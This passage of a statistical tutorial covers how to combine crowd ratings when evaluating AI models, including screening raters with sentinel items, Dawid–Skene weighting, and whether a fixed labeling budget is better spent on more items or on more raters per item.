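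Real workers would be harder to sort, because the simulated careless workers were right at most 50% of the time and the others at least 95%. Still, the simulation is a good reason to wait for more evidence before excluding someone. When Khashabi and colleagues used the system to evaluate German–English translation, they reviewed the sentinel results by hand and removed five of 88 workers. In earlier trials, a few such workers had done up to half the tasks. Some had started well and then begun to choose answers arbitrarily, so a weight based on early sentinels can become outdated.

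### Estimating accuracy without known answers

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that doesn't need test questions with known answers. It uses the fact that accurate raters tend to agree with one another, while guessers agree only by chance.

The Dawid–Skene method describes each rater with a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the rater gives each answer when a particular answer is true. For example, a strict safety rater might have this one:

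| True answer | Rater says "harmful" | Rater says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 5% |
| Safe | 30% | 70% |

This rater's "safe" is stronger evidence than their "harmful", which a single accuracy figure does not show. They are 14 times as likely to call a response "safe" when it is safe as when it is harmful, but only about three times as likely to call a response "harmful" when it is harmful as when it is safe.

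Weighting raters by accuracy can also reward people who aren't reading. If 5% of responses are harmful, someone who always says "safe" is right 95% of the time and gets a log-odds weight of 2.94. The two rows of their confusion matrix are identical, so their answers contain no information about the true label. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, found this pattern in Phrase Detectives, a game in which players label phrases in a text. One player, who had admitted to spamming, chose the same label at least 92% of the time whatever the true label was. A method that uses each rater's confusion matrix largely ignores such answers.

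The researcher usually starts with the share of votes for each answer, treats it as the probability that the answer is true, and uses these probabilities to make a first estimate of every confusion matrix. Two steps then alternate:

1. Estimate the labels. For each possible answer, multiply how common it is overall by the probability that each rater would have given their rating if it were true. Then scale the results so that they add up to 100%.
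2. Re-estimate the confusion matrices from these probabilities. An item with a 75% probability of yes counts as 0.75 of a "yes" item and 0.25 of a "no" item.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. In this example, four raters judge five items:

| Item | A | B | C | D | Probability of yes at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 75% | 80% |
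| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes | 75% | 80% |
| 3 | no | no | no | yes | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | 50% | 80% |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.5 "yes" items and 2.5 "no" items. A said yes to items 1, 2 and 5, which count as 2.0 "yes" items and 1.0 "no" item. A therefore says yes to 2.0 / 2.5 = 80% of "yes" items and 1.0 / 2.5 = 40% of "no" items. B gave the same answers and gets the same matrix. C said yes to items 1 and 4, which count as 1.0 of each kind, so C says yes 40% of the time whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", as does D.

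The new labels depend only on A's and B's votes. On item 5, each of their yes votes doubles the odds (0.8 / 0.4), so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability of yes is 80%. On items 3 and 4, each of their no votes divides the odds by three (0.2 / 0.6), so the odds become 1 to 9 and the probability of yes is 10%. The method breaks the tie on item 5 in favor of the two raters who agree with each other.

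After several more rounds, it would treat A and B as perfect and all five labels as certain, which five items can't justify. A and B may be accurate, or they may share a misconception, and the ratings would look the same either way.

### When the method fails

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that every item has one right answer, that a rater's habits don't change during the job, and that different raters' errors are independent once the true answer is known. It also assumes that a rater is as likely to make a given mistake on an easy item as on a hard one.

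Shared errors do the most damage. If three of five raters believe the same false statement, a method that estimates each rater's accuracy starts from a wrong majority. It then lowers the estimated accuracy of the two raters who disagree, and can give the wrong label a probability higher than its 60% share of the vote. The best protection is to include items with trusted answers.

The method also needs many ratings from each person, because a confusion matrix for a five-point scale has 20 separate percentages to estimate. In Snow and colleagues' data on whether one sentence follows from another, at least half the workers rated only 20 of the 800 items. Some newer versions pull each rater's matrix toward the group's, as the correction for sentinels above does.

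If there are too few ratings to estimate a full confusion matrix for each rater, a simpler option is to measure how often each rater agrees with the majority vote, then take a second vote in which each rater's weight is 2p − 1, where p is that rater's agreement rate. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) analyzes this method. It estimates only one number per rater, but it still uses agreement with the majority as a stand-in for accuracy.

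Even when Dawid–Skene picks the right labels, its probabilities tend to be too extreme. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared probabilities with known answers in 39 datasets of human ratings. Dawid–Skene labels were right less often than their probabilities implied, while majority labels were right more often than their share of the vote. The gap averaged 13.6 percentage points for Dawid–Skene and 12.0 for vote shares. The paper then used a single number, fitted to items with known answers, to adjust how extreme the probabilities were. This cut the gap to 5.9 points for Dawid–Skene but only to 10.6 for vote shares. The adjustment is worth making before using these probabilities as partial credit.

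### How much does weighting improve the labels?

Snow and colleagues weighted each worker's votes using a confusion matrix estimated from expert labels. They added one imaginary answer of each kind so that no worker was treated as perfect. With weighting, average accuracy across panels of two to ten workers rose by 4.0% on judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 3.4% on judging which of two events happened first. The third voting task, on the meaning of "president", had no room for improvement.

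These gains are probably larger than most studies can expect. The researchers repeatedly set aside 5% of the items for testing and used the expert labels for the other 95%, but a study with that many trusted labels would have little need for crowd ratings.

Paun and colleagues tested methods that don't use known answers. They compared six statistical models with majority vote on the three voting tasks from Snow and colleagues and on Phrase Detectives. The table includes MACE, the method from the RAG study, and a "pooled" version of Dawid–Skene that pulls raters toward the group:

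| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | MACE | Pooled Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 90% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| Which event came first? | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Meaning of "president" | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Phrase Detectives | 88% | 94% | 93% | 89% |

Weighting made no difference on two datasets and helped most on Phrase Detectives, where a handful of very good players supplied most of the labels and many weaker players supplied the rest. The pooled version of Dawid–Skene did worse there because it pulled its estimates for all players toward a single average, although the players formed two distinct groups. On the "president" data, it predicted new ratings better than the ordinary version, which overfitted the small dataset. No version is a safe default because the best method depends on the crowd.

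More recent results are similar. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and several models that also estimate each item's difficulty. The models that estimate difficulty came first on four of six datasets, but only by small margins. Modeling which categories raters confuse clearly helped on photos of similar-looking animals, where majority vote was right 81% of the time. These datasets contain photos, music and text rather than AI outputs.

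The closest test on ratings of AI responses comes from Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They applied Dawid–Skene to MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between model responses by 227 raters. Equal weighting had produced a tie in 12% of comparisons, and Dawid–Skene did so in 29%. They dropped the ties and trained a Llama 3 model on the remaining preferences, then measured how often its answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks:

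| Training preferences | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal weights, without the comparisons raters were least sure about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Dawid–Skene | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid–Skene, with more weight on comparisons where reliable raters agreed | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Dawid–Skene helped, but it scored only 0.2 points higher on Arena-Hard than leaving out the comparisons that raters were unsure about. Much of its benefit may come from dropping those comparisons. The experiment also measured the trained model's performance, not whether the labels were right, and preferences have no answer key to check them against. A second dataset in the study had no rater IDs, so it can't show whether weighting individual raters helps.

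Huang and colleagues also found that most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had judged very few comparisons. Excluding them for low scores would have penalized them for doing little work.

### Does weighting punish dissent?

All these methods treat disagreement as evidence of error. If 30 of 100 raters find a joke offensive and the other 70 don't, counting each of the 30 at half weight lowers the reported share from 30% to 18%. Dawid–Skene can label the joke "not offensive" with near certainty. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability scores may be biased against raters who hold valid minority views.

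A statistical model doesn't have to treat every difference in ratings as inaccuracy. For numerical ratings, Snow and colleagues estimated how far each worker's scores ran above or below the experts' on average, and how widely they scattered. Subtracting the first figure corrects for leniency, much as centering does. Under this model, the best weight is one over the square of the scatter, so a worker with half the scatter gets four times the weight. On the headline task, the correction raised the correlation with expert scores by an average of only 0.6%.

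A model can also estimate a separate answer for each group of raters. If people over 50 make up 20% of the raters but 40% of a product's users, their average rating should count for 40% of the result. This weights raters by how many users they represent rather than by how often they agree with the majority.

The reply is only partly convincing. On questions of opinion, scatter includes real differences in taste, so weighting raters by it still favors conventional ones. Demographic groups capture only some of the dissent, as the low agreement within groups in DICES-350 shows. A model that forms groups from the ratings instead can't distinguish a shared view from a shared mistake. For opinions, it is safer to exclude careless raters using sentinel questions with undisputed answers and count everyone else equally, apart from adjustments for who the users are.

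### When a plain vote or mean is good enough

Weights matter little when raters are about equally good. With three raters, weights change the verdict only if one person outweighs the other two combined. If two raters are right 75% and 80% of the time, the third must be right more than 92% of the time to outweigh them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which studies panels of AI judges, shows mathematically that the advantage of log-odds weights grows with the variance in accuracy.

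Majority vote isn't always the best rule, even when raters are equally accurate. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) proves that for yes/no items, when all raters are equally accurate and do as well on yes items as on no items, majority vote is as good as any rule if the rarer answer occurs more often than a single rater errs. In one of the paper's simulations, 20% of items had the rarer answer and each rater was wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote of three raters was right 78.6% of the time, compared with 80% for always giving the common answer and 84.1% for the best rule.

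Safety ratings often fail this condition. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful and three independent raters are each right 90% of the time. If only two flag a response, it has a 32% chance of being harmful, compared with 97% if all three flag it. A researcher who wants to find harmful responses should have an expert check those with two flags rather than discard them.

A plain mean is usually enough to compare two AI models when the same raters judge both. Equal weights are also better when each person rates only a few items, since estimated weights would be mostly noise. When there are enough ratings to estimate weights, calculating the result both ways takes little extra work. If a different model wins, the researcher should check the items whose labels changed and find out which raters' weights changed them.

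## With a fixed budget, is it better to add items or raters?

A researcher estimating a model's average rating should usually spend the money on new items, with one rater for each. More raters per item make sense when the items themselves are expensive, or when the study measures how raters' opinions differ on each item.

### The arithmetic for a mean rating

A mean rating depends partly on which items the researcher happened to pick, and partly on which ratings those items happened to get. Let σ²(items) be the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the items' true average ratings, and σ²(ratings) the variance of individual ratings around an item's average. If every rating comes from a different person, the variance of the overall mean is

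σ²(items) / N + σ²(ratings) / (N × K)

For a fixed number of ratings, N × K, the second term is the same however the researcher divides them up. The first term shrinks as N grows, so K = 1 is best. Suppose that on a five-point scale σ²(items) is 0.25 and σ²(ratings) is 0.75. With 1,000 ratings, the results are:

| Raters per item | Items | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
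| 2 | 500 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.057 |

For a fixed number of ratings, using K raters per item instead of one multiplies the variance by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the reliability of a single rating. Here ρ is 0.25, so five raters per item double the variance, and 1,000 ratings of 200 items give the same precision as 500 ratings of 500 items.

The loss from using more raters per response depends on how much the responses differ. If every response has a 40% chance of a flag from any rater, the responses are interchangeable, and 1,000 ratings give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points however many raters each response gets. If everyone would flag 30% of the responses and nobody would flag the rest, a second rating of the same response adds no information, and using five raters per response instead of one raises the standard error from 1.4 points to 3.2. In both cases,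 rating new responses is at least as good as adding raters to the same ones.

### When each item has its own cost

Sometimes the researcher pays for an item before anyone rates it, for example by hiring an expert to write the prompt. The study then costs N × (item cost + K × rating cost). For a fixed budget, a larger K still means fewer items, but it also spreads the cost of each item over more ratings. These two effects balance at

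best K = √[(item cost / rating cost) × (σ²(ratings) / σ²(items))]

If an item costs four times as much as a rating, and ratings of one item vary three times as much as the items do, the best K is √12, or about 3.5. With a budget of $420, 24 cents per item, 6 cents per rating and the variances above, the results are:

| Raters per item | Items | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.027 |
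| 3 | 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 778 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.025 |

Three to five raters per item is nearly as good as the best number, so rough estimates of the variances are enough. A pilot in which three people rate each of 50 items is sufficient to estimate both. The variance among an item's three ratings, averaged over the 50 items, estimates σ²(ratings). Subtracting a third of that from the variance of the 50 item averages gives σ²(items).

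Item costs include only what the researcher pays once per item. Reading a long response takes every rater time, so it raises the rating cost and lowers the best K. When prompts are plentiful and a model can produce another short response for a fraction of a cent, the formula gives a K below one, and the researcher should use one rater per item.

### When the same people rate many items

The first formula assumes that every rating comes from a different person, but most crowd workers rate many items. If R people share the work equally, σ²(ratings) splits into a part for differences in strictness between raters and a part for the remaining noise:

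σ²(items) / N + σ²(raters) / R + σ²(noise) / (N × K)

Adding items doesn't shrink the middle term. Suppose σ²(raters) is 0.16 and σ²(noise) is 0.59, which add up to the same 0.75 as before. If ten people rate 100 items each, the standard error is 0.130. If they rate 1,000 items each, it only falls to 0.127. But if 100 people rate ten items each, it falls to 0.049, with the same 1,000 ratings as the first case.

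The number of different people in a study therefore matters separately from K. A researcher can have one rater per item and still use hundreds of raters by limiting how many items each person may rate. But screening then costs more, because each new person has to answer the sentinel items.

Generalizability theory, which educational testing researchers use to plan exams, separates two kinds of error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, distinguishes absolute error, which includes anything that shifts all scores up or down, from relative error, which includes only what changes their order. A rater's strictness adds to absolute error. When the same raters score two models, strictness cancels out of the comparison, and the remaining rater error comes from differences in how much each person favors one model over the other.

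The tutorial also counts differences between raters as error when a result should hold for other raters of the same kind. It leaves consistent differences out of the error if the conclusion is only about the raters who took part, such as a company's own policy team.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) examined one to four raters of students' writing and found that going from one rater to two improved reliability the most. Similarly, a second rater halves the middle term, and a third removes only another sixth of the original amount.

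### One label per item for choosing the better classifier

Benchmarks usually compare models by accuracy, and their creators often take a majority vote among several raters to get a cleaner reference label for each item. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that with a large enough budget, collecting one label for each of many items gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two classifiers that answer yes/no questions.

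In their setup, one classifier is truly more accurate than the other by a margin ε. Each label is right with a probability q above one half, and the researcher picks the classifier that matches more labels. An item scores 1 if only the better classifier matches its label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two classifiers give the same answer. The researcher makes the right choice when the total is above zero. The expected score per item is

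(2q − 1) × ε

A vote of three raters increases q, and so the expected score per item, but leaves a third as many items. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a total strays far from its expected value, and the limit here depends on the number of items times the square of the expected score. To make up for the lost items, voting would have to multiply the expected score by √3, or about 1.73. It multiplies the score by 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the value for a single rater, and this is never more than 1.5.

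This isn't yet a proof, because Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper limit on the chance of error, and the true chance could be much lower in one case than in the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore use Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of error shrinks as the number of items grows. If an item scores 1 with probability x, −1 with probability y and 0 with probability z, the rate per item is

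−log(2√(xy) + z)

They show that K items with one label each always give a higher total rate than one item with a vote of K labels.

For example, suppose two classifiers are right on 80% and 70% of items, their errors are independent, and each label is right 70% of the time. With one label per item, the chance of failing to pick the better classifier falls roughly exponentially, at a rate of 0.0021 per label. With a majority vote of three labels per item, the rate is 0.0043 per item but only 0.0014 per label. With 600 labels in total, the better classifier scores higher about 94% of the time with one label per item, 89% with three and 87% with five.

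Cramér's theorem concerns large numbers of items, so the proof doesn't cover small budgets. Dorner and Hardt calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of accuracy, margin and label quality, and one label per item was consistently best. They conjecture that this is true for all combinations.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- Every label is more likely to be right than wrong. A common misconception breaks this assumption, although a vote wouldn't fix the problem either.
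- Labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better classifier gets right as on items that only the worse one gets right. This can fail if the worse classifier has trained on part of the test set and learned its labeling errors.
- Some items are harder to label than others, and this doesn't weaken the vote much more on items that only the worse classifier gets right.
- New items without labels cost almost nothing.

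Single labels also don't give the classifiers' true accuracies. In the example, the classifiers would match 62% and 58% of the labels, although they are right 80% and 70% of the time. The order is correct, but both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from ten points to four. One of the exceptions Dorner and Hardt make to their advice is when you need to estimate a classifier's error rate precisely. They also recommend collecting several labels for a small sample first, to find out whether the instructions are ambiguous.

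The theorem covers only questions with two answers and compares only fixed numbers of raters. Dorner and Hardt acknowledge that asking a third person only when the first two disagree could make repeated labels more competitive.

### Rare categories and a second rater

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) chose two raters per item to check descriptions of neurons, the small units that make up image-recognition models. A neuron described as "lizard" should respond strongly to pictures of lizards and weakly to others. Mechanical Turk workers marked which pictures contained the object, and the researchers calculated the correlation between those labels and the neuron's activity.

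To plan the study, the researchers had nine workers label each of 300 pictures for five neurons with clear descriptions. The workers were wrong 13% of the time. The researchers then drew smaller random sets of these ratings and compared the resulting correlations with the true ones.

The best number of raters depended on what the researchers assumed before seeing any ratings. When they assumed a 1% chance that each picture showed the object, two raters were best for most budgets. When they started from a guess by SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, one rater was best.

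A second rater can help when an object is rare, because it may still be unlikely to be there after one "yes". If an object appears in 1% of pictures, one worker's "yes" raises the chance that it is there to only 6%, and a second raises it to 31%. But if SigLIP's estimate is already 50%, one worker's "yes" raises the chance to 87%.

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted good results with both starting points, so they had two raters label each of 90 pictures per neuron. This cost 72 cents per description, or $720 for 1,000. Choosing the right pictures saved far more than choosing the number of raters. Favoring pictures that were likely to affect the correlation gave similar accuracy with about a thirtieth as many labels as random pictures required. The better way of combining ratings cut the cost by a further factor of about five.

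### Many raters per item for matching the spread of opinion

Single labels are poor at testing whether a model can predict how people divide. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment toxic. Model A predicts 70%, model B predicts 60%, and model C predicts 100%. A researcher scores each model by the average gap, in percentage points, between its prediction and the share of raters who say "toxic":

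| Raters per item | Model A (70%) | Model B (60%) | Model C (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 17.3 | 17.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.1 | 30.0 |
| Everyone | 0 | 10 | 30 |

With one rater, the perfect model scores worse than the one that ignores disagreement, and adding more comments of this kind would only make that wrong result more certain. With five raters, the two models are almost tied, because random variation in a group of five is larger than the difference between them. With 100 raters, the difference is clear.

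Pandita and colleagues studied the choice between items and raters with a simulator in *Forest vs Tree*. It works as follows:

1. For each item, the simulator draws the probability of each answer from a distribution that the researchers fitted to a real dataset.
2. It draws K human ratings with those probabilities.
3. Model A gives K answers with the same probabilities, so it imitates the raters as well as any model could.
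4. Model B gives K answers with slightly different probabilities, which the simulator gets by mixing in random ones.
5. A metric measures how closely each model matches the human ratings.

The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each design and tested whether A's lead was larger than chance would produce. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and values of K from 1 to 500. Their metrics included accuracy, which compares plurality answers, and total variation, which adds up the gaps between the shares. They also counted the items on which each model was closer to the raters and calculated Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for rarely giving an answer that raters often chose.

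The table shows the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant result when 30% of model B's probabilities came from the random mix. The best K for that budget is in brackets. D3code contains 4,554 items that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness, and Jobs contains tweets about work.

| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Toxicity | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) |
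| DICES-350 | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) |
| D3code | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) |

For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one metric, and Pandita and colleagues report that the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. For accuracy, however, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five sets of ratings. Korn and Welty, who worked on the study, conclude in their summary for Google that researchers often need more than ten raters per item, but that advice is too broad for a benchmark that reports accuracy.

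The designs that did best on total variation aren't practical either. With 1,000 ratings and K = 120, a study has only eight items, and with 250 ratings and K = 240, it has one. That can be enough in the simulator because model B is worse than A for the same reason on every item. Real models are good at some kinds of item and bad at others, so eight items can't represent a benchmark.

A separate set of simulations, with 2,500 ratings modeled on the Toxicity data, shows how often model A came out ahead:

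| Raters per item | Items | A ahead on accuracy | A ahead on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

As the number of raters per item rose and the number of items fell, accuracy became steadily worse for comparing the two models, partly because they often tie when there are only a few items. Total variation did worst at intermediate numbers of raters. With one rater per item, it is the same test as accuracy, since each item has only one answer to match. With hundreds, it detects differences in the spread of opinion. Five raters per item, the usual compromise, did worse than one on both metrics.

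The best K also depends on the statistical method, which is a good reason to be cautious about any single recommended number. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best K for total variation fell to between 1 and 8 on all five sets of ratings.

Homan and colleagues found a similar pattern for numerical ratings. With a fixed budget, increasing the number of raters per item, up to 100, could improve a test based on mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's scores and the raters' mean. Even with 1,000 items, this test needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. A test that counted the items on which each model was closer to the raters' mean worked better with more items and fewer raters per item, because a small change in that mean rarely changes which model is closer.

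*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on ratings from 3 to 100 people per item and found that the number of raters needed for training also depended on the metric.

### What happens when researchers track individual raters?

Both simulators treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They drew random samples from real ratings and kept track of who gave each one. For DICES, where everyone rated every conversation, they sampled both people and conversations, and used each sampled person's ratings of all the sampled conversations. For the Toxicity data, where the same five people rated every comment in a batch of 20, they sampled whole batches first. They then compared the results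 with those from samples that ignored who the raters were.

This table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result, with the best K in brackets. Mean absolute error here is the average gap between a model's share and the raters' share for each answer, so it is close to total variation.

| Data and metric | Ignoring who rated | Tracking who rated |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 (K = 40) | 5,000 (K = 40) |
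| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 (K = 1) | 2,500 (K = 1) |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 (K = 9) | 1,000 (K = 20) |

Tracking raters made the evidence weaker, as the formula with the extra term for raters predicts. For accuracy on the Toxicity data, the budget needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The researchers tested only a few budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. When the difference between the models was smaller, accuracy on DICES never gave a significant result if the researchers tracked raters, even with 50,000 ratings.

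The DICES result seems to contradict *Forest vs Tree*, where 1,000 ratings were enough for accuracy and one rater per item worked best. Tracking raters can't explain the difference, because the follow-up also needed 5,000 ratings and K = 40 when it ignored who the raters were. The first study also drew ratings from a fitted formula, while the second reused real ones, and the two made model B worse by different methods.

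The preference for K = 1 on the Toxicity data is also uncertain, because each comment had only five real ratings, so a sample of 20 had to repeat the same people's answers. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters and reran the follow-up's tests, the results were much like those for the Toxicity data. They suggest that the small number of raters may explain the similarity, so a larger group of different people might have helped on the Toxicity data as well.

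### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they measure different things. When a benchmark measures whether a model matches the answer most people would give, more items are usually better, because each one is another test and label errors affect both models being compared. If it measures whether a model predicts how people's answers split, more raters are necessary, because a few ratings per item can't show the split. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also concludes that the best way to divide a labeling budget depends on the objective.

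That doesn't explain the follow-up's accuracy result on DICES, but the setups also differ in how models answer. Dorner and Hardt assume that a classifier gives one fixed answer per item, however many people label it. In the simulators, each model gives K answers and the metric uses the most common one, so raising K changes the models' answers as well as the reference labels. DICES also has a third answer, "unsure", which the theorem doesn't cover. The follow-up therefore doesn't disprove the theorem, but it does show that adding items rather than raters isn't always better for accuracy.

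The theorem is the better guide for a benchmark in which each model gives one answer and is scored on agreement with a yes/no label. The simulation studies are more relevant to models that give varied answers or predict percentages, although none of them collected new ratings to test its recommended design.

### Do these results apply to output ratings?

The theorem and the simulations all concern reference labels, but part of the argument for more items also applies to output ratings. If a rater picks the better of two responses to each prompt, each choice adds 1 or −1 to the total, as each label does in the theorem. There may be no correct choice, but by the variance formula, one rater per prompt gives the most precise estimate of how often people prefer one model's responses.

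The argument for more raters also applies when the researcher wants to know how opinion divides on each response, for example to count the responses that would offend at least a fifth of readers. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their simulator to ratings of model outputs by leaving out the reference labels and modeling the ratings each model receives, but they didn't test this.

When two models answer the same prompts, the difficulty of a prompt affects both and cancels out of the comparison. The cost formula still gives the best K, but with σ²(items) replaced by the variance of the gap between the models from prompt to prompt. If the gap is about the same on every prompt, extra raters are nearly as useful as extra prompts.

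The most direct evidence on output ratings comes from machine translation. Riley and colleagues compared simulated studies in which one professional translator rated each translation with studies that used two translators per translation but covered half as many documents. They recommend one rater per item because it covers the most documents within the budget, but warn that ratings in other tasks could be more or less noisy.

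Their agreement figures show why the overall ranking can be reliable even when individual ratings are noisy. For English–Chinese, two translators' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of 0.29 on a single document and 0.85 over all the documents both had rated. For English–German, the figures were 0.40 and 0.69. Differences over single documents largely averaged out, but consistent differences between raters remained, so the researchers also recommend giving every rater an equal share of the work.

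How many people a ranking needs is a separate question from how many should rate each item. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) had more than 1,900 people make over 120,000 comparisons between recordings from seven text-to-speech systems in ten Indian languages. It took about 200 raters for a ranking of five systems to reach a correlation of at least 0.95 with the final ranking, but only about 100 for a ranking of all seven.

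Ranking more systems takes fewer people because the correlation they used drops less for the same error when the list is longer. Swapping two neighbors lowers it to 0.96 in a ranking of seven, which still passes, but to 0.90 in a ranking of five. Such a swap was likely because the second- and third-placed systems were statistically tied.

With 200 raters, about 1,000 sentences were enough to rank five or seven systems stably, and about 500 were enough for three systems. Adding more sentences mostly made the scores more precise without changing the order.

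These figures are a useful starting point, but the smaller samples came from the same data as the final ranking, so a new study with different people would probably agree with it less well. Adding raters also added comparisons. At the study's average of about 63 comparisons each, 100 raters would have supplied around 6,300, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having more people.

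A researcher who mainly wants to find the best model can also save money by rating weak models less. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, first have every model rated on five items. Each model's chance of getting the next rating is then proportional to one divided by its current rank, so the leader is three times as likely to get it as the model in third place. Their method never collects a second rating of the same output.

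Giving some models more ratings than others produced better rankings in a test on about 290,000 existing ratings from 37 translation evaluations, which averaged 15 models and 570 items each. Rankings were scored on how well the ranking from a partial budget matched the one from the full budget, with errors near the top counting most. Averaged over all budgets, the score was 0.951, compared with 0.924 when every model got the same number of ratings. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, adopted this kind of sampling for its human evaluation in 2026.

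The method gives less precise scores for weak models, so it doesn't suit a study that needs a good estimate for every model. Raters also see better outputs as the job goes on, and Zouhar and colleagues warn that this may change how raters use the scale. If raters become stricter, models that get most of their ratings late would look worse than they are.
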